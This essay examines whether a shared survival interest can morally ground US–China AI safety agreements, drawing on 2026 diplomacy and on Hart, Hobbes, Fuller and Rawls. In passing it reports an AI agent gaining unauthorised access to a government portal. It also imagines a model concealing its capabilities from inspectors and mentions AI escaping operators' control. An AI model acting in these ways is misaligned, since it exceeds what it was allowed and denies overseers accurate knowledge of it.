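# Can a shared interest in survival be the moral basis of AI safety agreements between rival states?

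## What have rival governments agreed about AI, and what is disputed about its moral basis?

An AI safety agreement between states is a commitment by two or more governments to limit, report on or jointly examine work on artificial intelligence (AI) that could do great harm. The dangers include AI systems that escape their operators' control, AI-assisted biological weapons, and wars that begin because a commander trusted a faulty AI assessment. The United States and China develop most of the leading AI systems, so any significant agreement needs both. They are also rivals, and they disagree about individual rights, democracy and what a just international order would look like.

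The two governments do seem to share a wish to avoid a disaster that would engulf them both. A survival norm turns that wish into a rule that no party may act in ways that risk a catastrophe for all. People can dispute whether this rule is a small piece of common morality or a bargain that each side will keep only as long as it benefits from it. The answer affects what one party can demand of the other once compliance becomes burdensome, and whether a body that enforces the rule has any right to give orders.

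### From Bletchley to Washington

In November 2023 the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, at a summit held by the British government at Bletchley Park. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they promised to cooperate in identifying the risks. The declaration had no legal force, set no limit on what a company or government could build, and created no office to oversee them.

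A narrower commitment followed a year later. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. American and Chinese officials had held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva that May. In *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Czech news site Centrum.cz treats the Lima statement as the forerunner of what the two countries discussed in 2026.

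Donald Trump, Biden's successor, met Xi three times between May and November 2026. The main result of the first meeting, a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, was a phrase for the relationship between the two countries. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House announced that they should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" on the basis of fairness and reciprocity. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the American and Chinese accounts for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. She concluded that the two sides meant different things by stability, and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Fudan University (2026) credited the Beijing meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. By July, according to Asia Times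 (2026), officials were planning a formal AI dialogue for the autumn, and Chinese state media and commentators were attributing American interest in it to fear of losing the AI race.

In September, China and the United States held their "first dialogue" on AI as part of their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published lists of results when it ended. Xinhua printed the Chinese list as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Under its seventh item, the two countries establish an AI dialogue "to exchange views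 on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and agree to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

The White House published almost the same sentences. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions together, and the most noticeable difference is that the American one has "super intelligence", or "SI", wherever the Chinese one has "AI". Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and his administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. AI researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, but an American statement about "SI" in late 2026 may concern only ordinary AI, such as software that sorts drone footage. The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to the new term, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"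 dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint reported in *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese officials went on writing "AI".

Neither of the two lists published in September defines an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. The lists do not settle whether Washington would have to call Beijing about such an event. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, observed that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement, and the lists support this, since they record plans to talk and to build a telephone line.

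### Shenzhen, and the position in early December

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding about military AI. At one point he said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. At another, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would cover many decisions in targeting and air defence, while the second might cover only choices that generals and presidents already make themselves.

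VOA reported that the governments issued no written statement of the understanding after the talks. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi's view that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's advice to both sides, not as an agreement, and does not mention military operations. Centrum.cz asked what human involvement would mean in practice, since a commander might approve a whole operation once or confirm each strike. Neither government has explained this or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The evidence for the understanding is therefore the word of one American cabinet member, with some support from Trump, who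 told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, Epoch Times, 2026).

On the same day, by contrast, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews, in *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The leaders were therefore willing to sign a statement about catastrophe when it concerned nuclear weapons, a long-established threat.

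Trump also used the summit to reject global rules for AI. VOA quoted him as saying that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Euronews, in *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), contrasted this with Xi's call for human control. After the summit, however, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", so long as these did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reported. These positions are consistent if Trump objects to rules from a world body but accepts rules that he negotiates with Xi in person, though that reading is charitable, given that he also opposed "anything to control" AI.

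It is unclear how far the September plans have advanced. UDN reported that the two governments had set 27 November for the next round of the AI dialogue. But in early December The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have met again on the issue in Shenzhen. In September the two armed forces had also promised to quickly conclude a separate memorandum on military crisis communication. That memorandum was moving slowly too, amid differing views within the US administration, according to The Korea Times in *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

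### What the governments give as their reasons

The September lists give no reason for the AI dialogue beyond the phrase about risks and benefits, so any fuller explanation of why the two governments agreed has to come from what officials have said elsewhere.

American officials mostly talk about interests. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times article *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and warned that "our interests will not always coincide". He also spoke of the responsibilities of leadership and of moments when "common purpose must prevail over competing interests". According to the Yeni Şafak article *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, the dangers he has named are uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons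 capabilities to non-state actors. These dangers threaten both governments whatever they think of each other, so they are a natural subject for talks between rivals.

Chinese officials use moral language more readily. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue a pathway towards "AI for good and for all" and tied it to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Asked whether talks between two countries could suffice for governing AI worldwide, he replied that the United Nations should be the main channel. China is also promoting its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. But moral language is weak evidence of moral motives. The White House also used "fairness and reciprocity" in May, in support of a phrase that, on Liu's reading, the two governments understood differently.

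Before the September summit, each government had treated appeals to common survival as attempts to help the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* recounts that Trump had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while China's leadership and the media it backs had treated an American executive's warnings as "fearmongering" to help the United States.

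The deeper difficulty with inferring motives from this record is that the arrangements have required the parties to give up so little. Bessent stressed that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and said in the same interview that the United States "must stay ahead" in the race. A government that cares only about its own advantage and one that cares about humanity would both accept a rule that demands so little. Telling them apart would take a rule that required one side to give up a lead, and both sides have signalled reluctance to do that. Trump has put the price in trillions of dollars. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal, though he would accept restrictions on systems that can rewrite their own goals.

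### Interests, values and the right to rule

This record raises two questions. Is the shared interest in avoiding an AI catastrophe also a shared value? And can that interest make an agreement legitimate, or only useful to those who sign it?

An interest is whatever makes its holder better off, while a value is something its holder thinks is worth protecting even when doing so does not benefit them. For example, two farmers whose land lies below the same dam both want it to hold because a flood would drown their own fields, and neither needs to care about the other. If an engineer offered one of them a sluice that would send all the water onto his neighbour's side, he would lose his self-interested reason to look after the dam, but he would still have a reason if he valued the lives in the valley.

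Philosophers draw a similar distinction between prudential and moral reasons. A prudential reason applies to someone because acting on it serves their interests, while a moral reason can apply even to someone who would gain by ignoring it. The nuclear sentence from Shenzhen shows how easily diplomatic language can blur the two. Its claim that a nuclear war "cannot be won" gives a prudential reason not to start one. The claim that such a war "must never be fought" may simply follow from the first, or it may state a prohibition that would stand even if somebody found a way to win. A leader can sign on either understanding without disclosing which.

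If rivals share a moral value here, it is probably a minimal one. The political philosopher Michael Walzer distinguishes thin morality, the few moral demands that people from different cultures recognise in one another, from thick morality, the full moral outlook of a particular society with its history, institutions and reasons. "Do not gamble with everyone's lives" is a plausible candidate for thin morality. An American might justify this demand by rights that no government may override, and a Chinese official by a state's duty to secure its people's welfare. Each justification belongs to a thick morality, and the other party may reject it while accepting the demand. On this view, the demand could be moral even though the parties agree on little else. Sceptics hold that it is purely prudential and that its moral wording adds nothing. The dispute is usually described using John Rawls's distinction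 between a modus vivendi, which each party keeps because it suits its interests under the present balance of power, and an overlapping consensus, which each accepts as morally right for reasons from its own outlook.

Legitimacy is a separate issue, and the word has two senses. Normative legitimacy is the right to rule or to make binding rules. Sociological legitimacy is being widely believed to have that right. A government that wins through undetected fraud has sociological legitimacy but may lack normative legitimacy. An honestly elected government can lose sociological legitimacy if people believe a false rumour about it. Both kinds of legitimacy differ from usefulness. A passer-by who directs traffic after an accident may help everybody, but she still has no right to fine a driver who ignores her.

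### An invented pact

The arrangements of 2026 are too limited to test these distinctions much, so a fictional pact will serve as the example. In it, two rival states, A and B, accept a limit on compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, which roughly indicates how capable the model will be. Neither state may allow a training run above the limit until both have reviewed it. Each must report within 24 hours any loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control. A joint inspectorate, with staff from both states, may suspend a run for 30 days.

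Suppose a company in state A is two months into a run that both A and its rival B have approved. The inspectors see test results that suggest the model is concealing what it can do, and they order a halt. A's own experts think the results are harmless, and a 30-day halt would let B's companies catch up. A has a prudential reason to obey if the danger is real, or if defiance would wreck a pact that A needs. If A becomes confident that neither is true, that reason disappears. A moral reason, such as a duty not to impose a grave risk on others or a duty to keep a promise, could remain. The inspectors have normative legitimacy if they have a right to be obeyed even when they are mistaken, and sociological legitimacy if A's engineers, soldiers and voters believe they have that right. The run may also endanger people in other states, who did not sign the pact.

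Two of the pact's three provisions have weak real-world counterparts. The reporting duty resembles the incident channel, but the channel has no published deadline and no agreed definition of an incident. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, has urged the two governments to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report, according to The Free Press Journal. Joint review loosely resembles the exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release that Bessent hoped for, according to The Straits Times, though the two sides would compare methods and not inspect each other's models. The power to suspend a run has no counterpart, because none of the arrangements that the United States and China have made public creates a body able to order a company or a government to stop. The question about interests and values already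 applies to the talks of 2026, but the question about a right to rule arises mainly for pacts that no one has yet made, since answering a hotline doesn't require such a right.

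## What did Hart derive from the wish to survive, and does it hold between states?

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the best-known attempt to derive rules from a shared wish to survive without first settling what is just or good. It appears in *Laws and Morals*, the ninth chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). As a legal positivist, Hart thought a rule could be valid law and still be wicked. But he saw some sense in the natural law doctrine that human reason can discover rules of conduct that hold everywhere. He called the defensible part of it the minimum content of natural law, meaning the rules any society must have if its members are to survive together.

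Hart was writing mainly about individuals who live under one government. His argument is attractive for rival states because it assumes little agreement between them, but it relies on facts about human beings that may not be true of states.

### From the wish to live to a set of rules

Hart begins with the observation that most people, most of the time, want to go on living. For Aristotle and Aquinas, survival was only the lowest layer of the human good, which also included the life of the intellect or the knowledge of God. People can reasonably dispute those higher layers, so Hart followed Thomas Hobbes and David Hume in relying on survival alone. He also treated the wish to live as a fact about people that could have been otherwise, rather than as the proper goal nature sets for them.

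Hart gives two reasons for treating the wish to survive as special. First, concepts such as danger, harm, need and disease would make no sense without a general wish to live. Second, and more simply, anyone who asks how people should live together has already assumed that they mean to live, because the question concerns what he calls "social arrangements for continued existence".

He then adds five facts about human beings, which he calls truisms. People are vulnerable, since almost anyone can injure or kill almost anyone else, so rules against violence come before all others. They are also approximately equal. Even the strongest person has to sleep, so nobody can dominate the rest alone for long, and everyone gains from mutual restraint. Their altruism is limited, so they need rules against harming others, but they can keep those rules because they are not bent on destruction at any cost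 to themselves.

Resources are limited too. People have to grow and store food, which is impossible if anyone may trample the field or empty the barn, so a society needs some form of property, though not necessarily private property. People also divide up their work and exchange goods and services at different times, so they need a way to bind themselves in advance, which promising provides. Finally, people have limited understanding and strength of will. Most can see that the rules benefit them, but all feel tempted at times to put their immediate interests first, and some give in. In all but very small societies, it would be foolish to obey while others cheated freely. Hart concludes that a society also needs organised sanctions, whose main purpose is to protect those who would have obeyed anyway.

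Hart argues that these facts give people reasons for having the rules, and he distinguishes reasons from causes. Suppose psychologists discovered that no society keeps its laws unless parents feed infants in a certain way. The feeding would be a cause of obedience, but it would not be anyone's reason for obeying. Vulnerability does give people who want to live a reason to accept a rule against killing. If the rules did not serve survival, people would have no reason to obey them voluntarily, and without enough voluntary obedience nobody could force the rest to obey.

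Hart calls the resulting need for such rules a "natural necessity". No human society can do without rules against killing while human bodies remain as they are, though it could if people grew shells that no weapon could pierce. The need for these rules is therefore neither true by definition, like the statement that a triangle has three sides, nor something that just happens to be true, like the statement that most countries have a national anthem.

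Hart's argument does not make survival a moral ideal, because a person can have a reason to accept the rules without thinking that survival is noble or that other people's survival matters. Hart says that people's motives for obeying include calculation, concern for others and respect for the rules themselves. Later in the chapter he says that even people who accept a legal system voluntarily don't have to think they are morally bound by it. The notes to the book's third edition describe the minimum content as concerned with things that are "universally valuable". That implies these things are worth wanting, but Hart's argument only needs people to want them.

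### The five facts among states that build AI

Hart's point about vulnerability applies to states better now than it once did. Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations who drew on Hart, argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states had traditionally been harder to destroy than people. A state does not sleep, and an enemy could seldom destroy it in a single blow. Bull thought that nuclear weapons had put this in doubt, because they could destroy a state as suddenly as a person can be killed. An engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond anyone's control might make states vulnerable in the same way.

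But Hart meant vulnerability to attack by other people. An AI catastrophe could begin with an accident in a laboratory whose owners meant no harm, so a rule against attacking one another would not be enough. States would need the survival norm, which also forbids recklessness. A harder problem for applying Hart's argument to AI is that the claim that an AI system could kill millions is a forecast rather than a truism like the fact that a knife can kill, and Trump had dismissed that forecast before the September summit. A government that rejects it can accept all of Hart's reasoning and still deny that it needs the rule.

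Approximate equality is the one fact on Hart's list that he himself thought did not hold between states. He illustrated its importance by pointing to international life, where "vast disparities in strength and vulnerability" had for centuries made organised sanctions between states impossible and kept law away from matters that states regarded as vital. He left open whether atomic weapons would even out these disparities once every state could have them. Doomen (2011), in *The Meaning of 'International Law'*, likewise finds no approximate equality between states, and points to the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto measures against itself.

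The United States and China are among those five, and they are a partial exception to Hart's claim. Each has nuclear weapons and leading AI companies, and neither could subdue the other without intolerable losses. They may be equal enough for mutual restraint to make sense between them, though not between either of them and, say, Kenya. AI could also upset this balance, and each side may be trying to use it to do so. Hart imagined people "immensely stronger than others and better able to dispense with rest", who would gain much from aggression and little from compromise. A state that expects its AI research to give it that kind of superiority has a reason to postpone any agreement until then, while one that expects its rival to get there first has a reason to want an agreement now.

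Limited altruism fits governments well. They care more about their own citizens than about foreigners, but few of them want to destroy the world. It fits less well with some of the non-state groups whose access to dangerous weapons worries Bessent. A sect that welcomed a pandemic would be one of Hart's devils, and no agreement to mutual restraint would work with it. But the two governments can promise each other to keep dangerous tools out of its hands. An AI system that had escaped control would not be a party to any agreement either, so the rules would have to bind the people who build and run such systems.

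Limited resources are the weakest part of the analogy. Hart's case for property rests on the need for food, and people don't need AI chips to stay alive. States do compete for chips, electricity and skilled engineers, but a rule that protected each side's holdings would mainly serve commerce. It would contribute to survival less directly, because a limit on computing power means little unless the parties know who controls which data centres, and a state that steals a rival's model may run it without the rival's safeguards.

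The need for promises carries over to states much more directly. Hart thought that people need promises most when they exchange services that fall due at different times. Restraint in AI development has this form, since one state halts a training run today in return for the other's promise to halt one next year. Hart's argument shows that states which want this kind of exchange need some practice of promising, but it doesn't settle whether a promise binds a government that later regrets it.

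Limited understanding is a greater problem for these governments than it was for the people Hart described. He thought that the benefits of the basic rules were obvious, and that weak will and short sight explained most violations. With AI, careful and well-meaning experts disagree about how dangerous a given system is. Limited strength of will is also a problem, because a government facing an election, or a company about to overtake its competitor, will tend to prefer short-term gains. By Hart's reasoning, these limits call for organised sanctions to protect the side that keeps its word, but he also thought that the inequality of states makes such sanctions unworkable.

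### Rules without a common enforcer

Hart took up this difficulty in his tenth chapter, on international law. He imagined a sceptic who argues that if rules against violence and organised sanctions are necessary within a state, they must be equally necessary between states, so international law without sanctions is not really law. Bisogni (2021), in *The Question To Be Faced Is One of Fact*, traces Hart's reply to the list of five facts. Because states are unequal, threats of sanctions may not deter the strongest, and carrying them out may endanger everybody. States also have less need of a police force than individuals do, because a war is public, whereas one person can kill another in secret. Even the strongest power that starts a war risks a great deal for an uncertain result. States can therefore have real rules against violence with no central body to enforce them.

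This reply is less reassuring for AI than for invasion. An army crossing a border is easy to see, but a training run takes place inside a building and may look from outside like any other use of a data centre. A state that secretly exceeded an agreed limit would do so without the publicity that Hart relied on. An AI agreement may therefore need inspection even if it can manage without punishment. Inspectors would supply some of that publicity, and a state that learned of a violation could at least stop restraining itself.

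Hart concluded that international law is law but not a legal system. In his terms, it has primary rules, which tell states what they must or must not do, but lacks a developed set of secondary rules for recognising valid rules, changing them and deciding whether someone has broken them. Lesser (2014), in *H.L.A. Hart on International Law*, disputes this, arguing that secondary rules exist between states but are often unclear or ineffective. Lefkowitz (2017), in *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?*, defends Hart, contending that Hart's main point was the absence of a division of labour in which specialised bodies make, apply and enforce the law on everyone's behalf.

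The defects Hart found in societies with only primary rules matter more for AI agreements than the label does. As *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart* (Payandeh, 2010) summarises them, people in such societies cannot settle doubts about what the rules are, deliberately change them when conditions change, or get an authoritative decision on whether someone has broken one. The US–China arrangements of 2026 have all three defects. The published texts leave "incident" undefined, do not provide for revising the commitments as the technology improves, and do not name anyone to decide whether a government should have used the incident channel.

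Bodies that could do these things would be useful, but Hart warned that officials with central powers can oppress people whose support they do not need, in a way that a simple society without officials could not. An AI inspectorate could oppress weaker states in the same way if two powerful states controlled it and it could also give orders to the weaker ones.

Bull took Hart's argument further into international politics. He held that all societies pursue three elementary goals: some security against violence, the keeping of agreements, and stable possession of things. These goals match the rules Hart derived, and Bull cited Hart's truisms in support of them. He thought that among states they take the form of limits on war, respect for treaties, and recognition of one another's territory and jurisdiction. He believed states could pursue these goals without a world government, partly because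 states differ from individuals in the ways Hart had noticed.

Bull also listed goals specific to the society of states, putting the preservation of that society first and the independence of individual states lower. He observed that great powers had repeatedly partitioned or absorbed small states in the name of the balance of power. Acting on a common interest in the survival of the whole can therefore harm some of its members. Bull did not claim that order outranks justice. Like Hart, he described what a society needs to function and left open how much anyone should sacrifice for it.

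### A minimum that leaves people out

Hart openly acknowledged that his minimum guarantees little. A society must protect enough of its members to secure their cooperation, but it need not protect all of them. In slave-owning societies, rules against violence, theft and broken promises protected the owners from one another. Hart also cited Nazi Germany and South Africa. In each of these societies, a dominant group whose members cooperated could use its combined power to hold down the rest, who were, in his words, "its victims, not its beneficiaries". A system can contain everything that the wish to survive requires and still be gravely unjust.

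International law has a similar history. Lefkowitz suggests that one might read Hart as holding that a working international order restrains violence, theft and fraud between states, but adds that it did not restrain them between states and their colonies. Two AI powers could repeat this pattern by banning dangerous experiments on their own soil while allowing them in poorer countries, or by agreeing to keep advanced chips from everyone else in the name of safety.

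Hart's argument gives some reason not to exclude others. He thought that a system that genuinely looks after everyone's vital interests will be more stable than one that serves a dominant group. For AI, this gives the two powers a strong reason to include any country whose laboratories could cause a catastrophe, since leaving it out would endanger them, but little reason to consider a country that could only suffer from one. Hart did say that denying the basic protections to people who are willing to accept the restrictions offends principles that all modern states at least claim to accept. But those are principles of justice, and he did not derive them from the wish to survive.

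### Fuller's objection

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in a long debate about law and morality, doubted Hart's claim that the great majority of people want to live even in terrible misery. He also questioned whether the claim would matter much to moral theory even if true. He borrowed Aquinas's example of a captain who would never leave port if his highest aim were to preserve his ship. On this view, people value their lives largely for what they can do with them. Fuller thought that if natural law had one central principle, it was to keep open the channels through which people tell one another what they perceive, feel and want. Communication had helped humanity survive, and he expected that it would have to do so again if people were to escape their own powers of destruction, but he also thought it was part of what makes life worth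 living.

Hart has a good answer to much of this. He described survival as the lowest layer of the traditional account and never claimed it was the highest human aim. His argument needs only the premise that people generally want to live, whatever else they want. Fuller's own principle depends on that premise too, since people must be alive to communicate. And if people cannot survive together without communicating, Hart can add open channels of communication to his list of necessary arrangements without changing his method.

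The captain example still shows a limit of Hart's argument, which identifies what people need to survive at all but not how much risk they should accept for the sake of something else. A government that put survival above everything would forbid any AI research that carried the slightest chance of catastrophe. Neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to do that, because both want the wealth, medicine and military strength they expect from AI. They therefore have to decide how dangerous a system may be before the survival norm forbids it, and they cannot decide this from the wish to survive alone.

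Fuller's principle also describes what the two governments agreed in 2026 better than Hart's rules do. They agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, which open communication but prohibit nothing. These may be a sensible start for governments that do not yet agree on what the dangers are, but on their own they would allow both sides to continue with something reckless while keeping each other fully informed.

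### What the argument gives the example pact

Suppose that states A and B both want to survive and both accept that an uncontrolled AI system could kill much of their populations. Hart's reasoning then supports four elements of their pact:

- a rule against training runs that seriously endanger both populations;
- settled knowledge of who controls which data centres and models, so that each state can answer for its own;
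- a recognised way of making binding commitments, because A will sometimes have to halt before B does;
- some means of discovering violations, so that the state which keeps its word does not lose out to one that cheats.

Human vulnerability doesn't explain the details of the agreement, such as why A must report an incident within 24 hours and not 36, or why the inspectors may suspend a run for 30 days. Lesser points to Hart's remark that law, unlike morality, can contain rules that nobody thinks are better than the alternatives, such as the exact width of a state's territorial waters. A and B need to set some reporting deadline, and either 24 or 36 hours would do.

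The four elements are necessary only in Hart's sense, so his argument gives A's leaders a reason to comply only while they believe that the danger is real and that it threatens A as well as B. One minister in A may accept the elements out of calculation and another out of concern for the people of B. Hart's derivation does not show whether A would wrong those people by abandoning the pact.

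## Is a shared interest in survival already a shared value?

When officials say that two governments share an interest in survival, they may mean that the governments' interests coincide, that the governments have a common aim, or that the governments hold a shared value. The example of an imaginary virus makes the differences easier to see.

Suppose a virus is spreading, and state A wants A's citizens to survive it while state B wants B's citizens to survive it. Their interests are alike, but they want different outcomes. If there is too little vaccine for both countries, these matching interests will lead them to compete for it.

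Now suppose the virus could kill everyone, and no country can protect itself while the virus circulates anywhere. A and B then have a common aim. Both want a single outcome, the survival of humanity, even if each wants it only for the sake of its own people.

Finally, suppose A's citizens turn out to be immune, so that A has little self-interested reason to fight the virus. If A's leaders still think the lives of B's citizens give them a reason to help, and B's leaders would think the same in A's position, the two governments share a value. Both hold that anyone's survival gives everyone a reason to protect it. Philosophers call such a reason agent-neutral. By contrast, A's reason to save people because they are its own citizens is agent-relative.

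Governments that believe AI could cause a catastrophe that spares nobody share at least the aim of preventing it. Bessent claimed that much when he spoke of a "common purpose", and governments can share this aim even if each cares only about its own citizens. Hobbes and John Rawls hold opposing views on whether such an aim is already a moral agreement.

### Hobbes on peace as an agreed good

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), "Of Other Laws of Nature", Thomas Hobbes builds an argument for morality on the fact that people disagree about what is good. He says people call things good when they want them and evil when they want to avoid them. Because their appetites differ, so do their judgments, and the same person may praise something one day and condemn it the next. Without a government, each person's appetite is the only measure of good and evil, and the resulting disputes lead to war.

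But war threatens whatever each of them wants. Hobbes concludes that "all men agree on this, that peace is good", and that they must therefore approve of the means to peace. He counts justice, gratitude, modesty, equity and mercy as moral virtues because they are among these means. He thinks earlier philosophers praised the same virtues without seeing that they are good because they let people live together peacefully and comfortably.

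This argument would support more than a ban on recklessness. Hobbes says that nobody making peace should keep a right he would deny to the others, so A could not exempt its own military training runs while limiting B's. He also says that nobody should judge his own case, and that a judge of a factual dispute between two parties has to rely on a third party. If A's and B's inspectors disagreed about whether a model was concealing its abilities, an inspectorate staffed only by the two states might have no way to settle it, so Hobbes's reasoning favours bringing in inspectors from elsewhere.

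Whether A and B would then share a value depends on what "good" means. Hobbes held that the object of every voluntary act is some good to the person who does it. On that view, each state calls peace good because peace serves that state, so their reasons remain agent-relative. A follower of Hobbes could reply that there is nothing more to share, because if "good" only names what people want, something that everyone wants is as good as anything can be. This reply won't satisfy someone who thinks that B's citizens matter whether or not A wants them to live.

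Hobbes distinguished between doing what justice requires and being just. A person who keeps an agreement out of fear is "guiltless" but not just, because he acts for the benefit he expects. A just person takes care that all his actions are just, and would scorn to owe his comfort to fraud or a broken promise. Hobbes thought this quality was rare. So A and B could agree that keeping agreements is a virtue and keep the pact for years without either having that virtue.

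Hobbes also limited what the agreed good requires. His laws of nature always require people to want peace and to make an "unfeigned and constant endeavour" towards it, but they require people to act on them only when it is safe, since someone who kept all his promises while nobody else did would be easy prey. By this standard, A need not halt its research alone, but it would fall short if it negotiated merely to gain time.

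### Why sovereigns could tolerate hostility

Hobbes did not think rulers had the same need for a common authority as their subjects. *Hobbes and the International Anarchy* (Bull, 1981) examines the relevant passage in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*. Hobbes wrote there that sovereigns face one another in the "posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries. But the power they use to threaten foreigners also keeps order at home and protects their subjects' industry, so their hostility does not produce the misery that individuals suffer without a government.

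Bull points out that Hobbes never proposed a covenant by which sovereigns would submit to a common power. Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, adds that Hobbes expected peace treaties to bring only temporary relief.

A danger that could kill the subjects as well as their rulers may undermine this exception. Hobbes thought that individuals needed a government partly because even the weakest could kill the strongest, a rough equality that Hart later stressed. Hart left open whether atomic weapons would make states equal in this way. David Gauthier suggested in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) that the spread of nuclear weapons was making states more equal, and that international relations were coming to resemble Hobbes's state of nature. Some writers went further and argued that states therefore needed a world government. Kavka (1987), in *Nuclear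 Weapons and World Government*, called this the Nuclear World Government Argument.

Bull was sceptical. The spread of nuclear weapons had not made states equally vulnerable, and the fear of nuclear death had not driven them towards a world government. Many people thought this fear made the existing system of states safer. The nuclear powers remained armed and watchful against each other, though they were more cautious than before.

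Hobbes's exception may last longer for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal costs citizens money and gives them little beyond security, while competition in AI brings them new medicines, profits and jobs, though some also lose their jobs. Until a catastrophe happens, rivalry between governments could go on supporting their subjects' industry, much as Hobbes described. He also gave rulers a duty to provide more than survival. In his thirtieth chapter, he says the safety of the people includes "all other contentments of life" that they can acquire lawfully without danger to the state. A ruler who followed him would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the wealth lost by limiting AI. The exception fails only when the risk outweighs those gains. The ruler then has a stronger prudential reason to seek an agreement, but that reason is still not agent-neutral.

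### People who rank a cause above their lives

Hobbes's own account also makes his claim that everyone agrees about peace seem too simple. In the fifteenth chapter he says that most people would rather risk their lives than go without revenge. He describes others who value eternal happiness above life on earth and think it praiseworthy to kill or depose their ruler to gain it. He answers that nobody has natural knowledge of what happens after death, so breaking one's word in the hope of a reward there cannot be a rule of reason.

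The American philosopher S. A. Lloyd built an interpretation of *Leviathan* around such people. In *Ideals as Interests in Hobbes's Leviathan* (1992), she argued that Hobbes's main problem was the disorder caused by "transcendent interests", which people are willing to die for. A ruler cannot control these people by threatening to kill them. Lloyd thought Hobbes devoted about half of the book to religion because he was trying to persuade believers, with arguments they could accept, that obeying their ruler was compatible with their duty to God.

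Governments also honour causes that people die for, such as national independence, liberty or revolution. But someone who puts such a cause above his own life need not put it above everyone's. A soldier who dies for his country expects the country to outlive him, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy the country too. Most causes therefore give their followers a reason to support a survival norm, the exceptions being causes whose reward lies outside this world.

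The greater difficulty, which Fuller raised against Hart with his example of the captain, is that wanting to survive does not settle how much risk to accept. Two rival governments could both sincerely want humanity to survive and still disagree about this. One might accept a one per cent chance of catastrophe to avoid what it regards as near-certain domination by the other, while the other might think that no political outcome could justify that risk.

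### Rawls's treaty between two states

The American political philosopher John Rawls denied that agreement on interests could replace agreement on values. He thought Hobbes appealed to the fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life because Hobbes saw no other basis for political argument in a country divided by religion and class. But in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) thought that citizens of established democracies could find a better one.

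Rawls's standard example of a modus vivendi is a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Prudent negotiators make sure that neither state would gain by violating the treaty, and that everyone knows this. Each state then complies out of national interest, which includes an interest in its reputation for honouring treaties. But both remain "ready to pursue their goals at the expense of the other" if conditions change. Rawls contrasted this with the kind of agreement he hoped for among citizens. An AI pact between rivals is likely to begin as a modus vivendi.

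Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi. In an overlapping consensus, people agree on something that is itself moral, accept it on moral grounds, and would keep supporting it if their own side became dominant.

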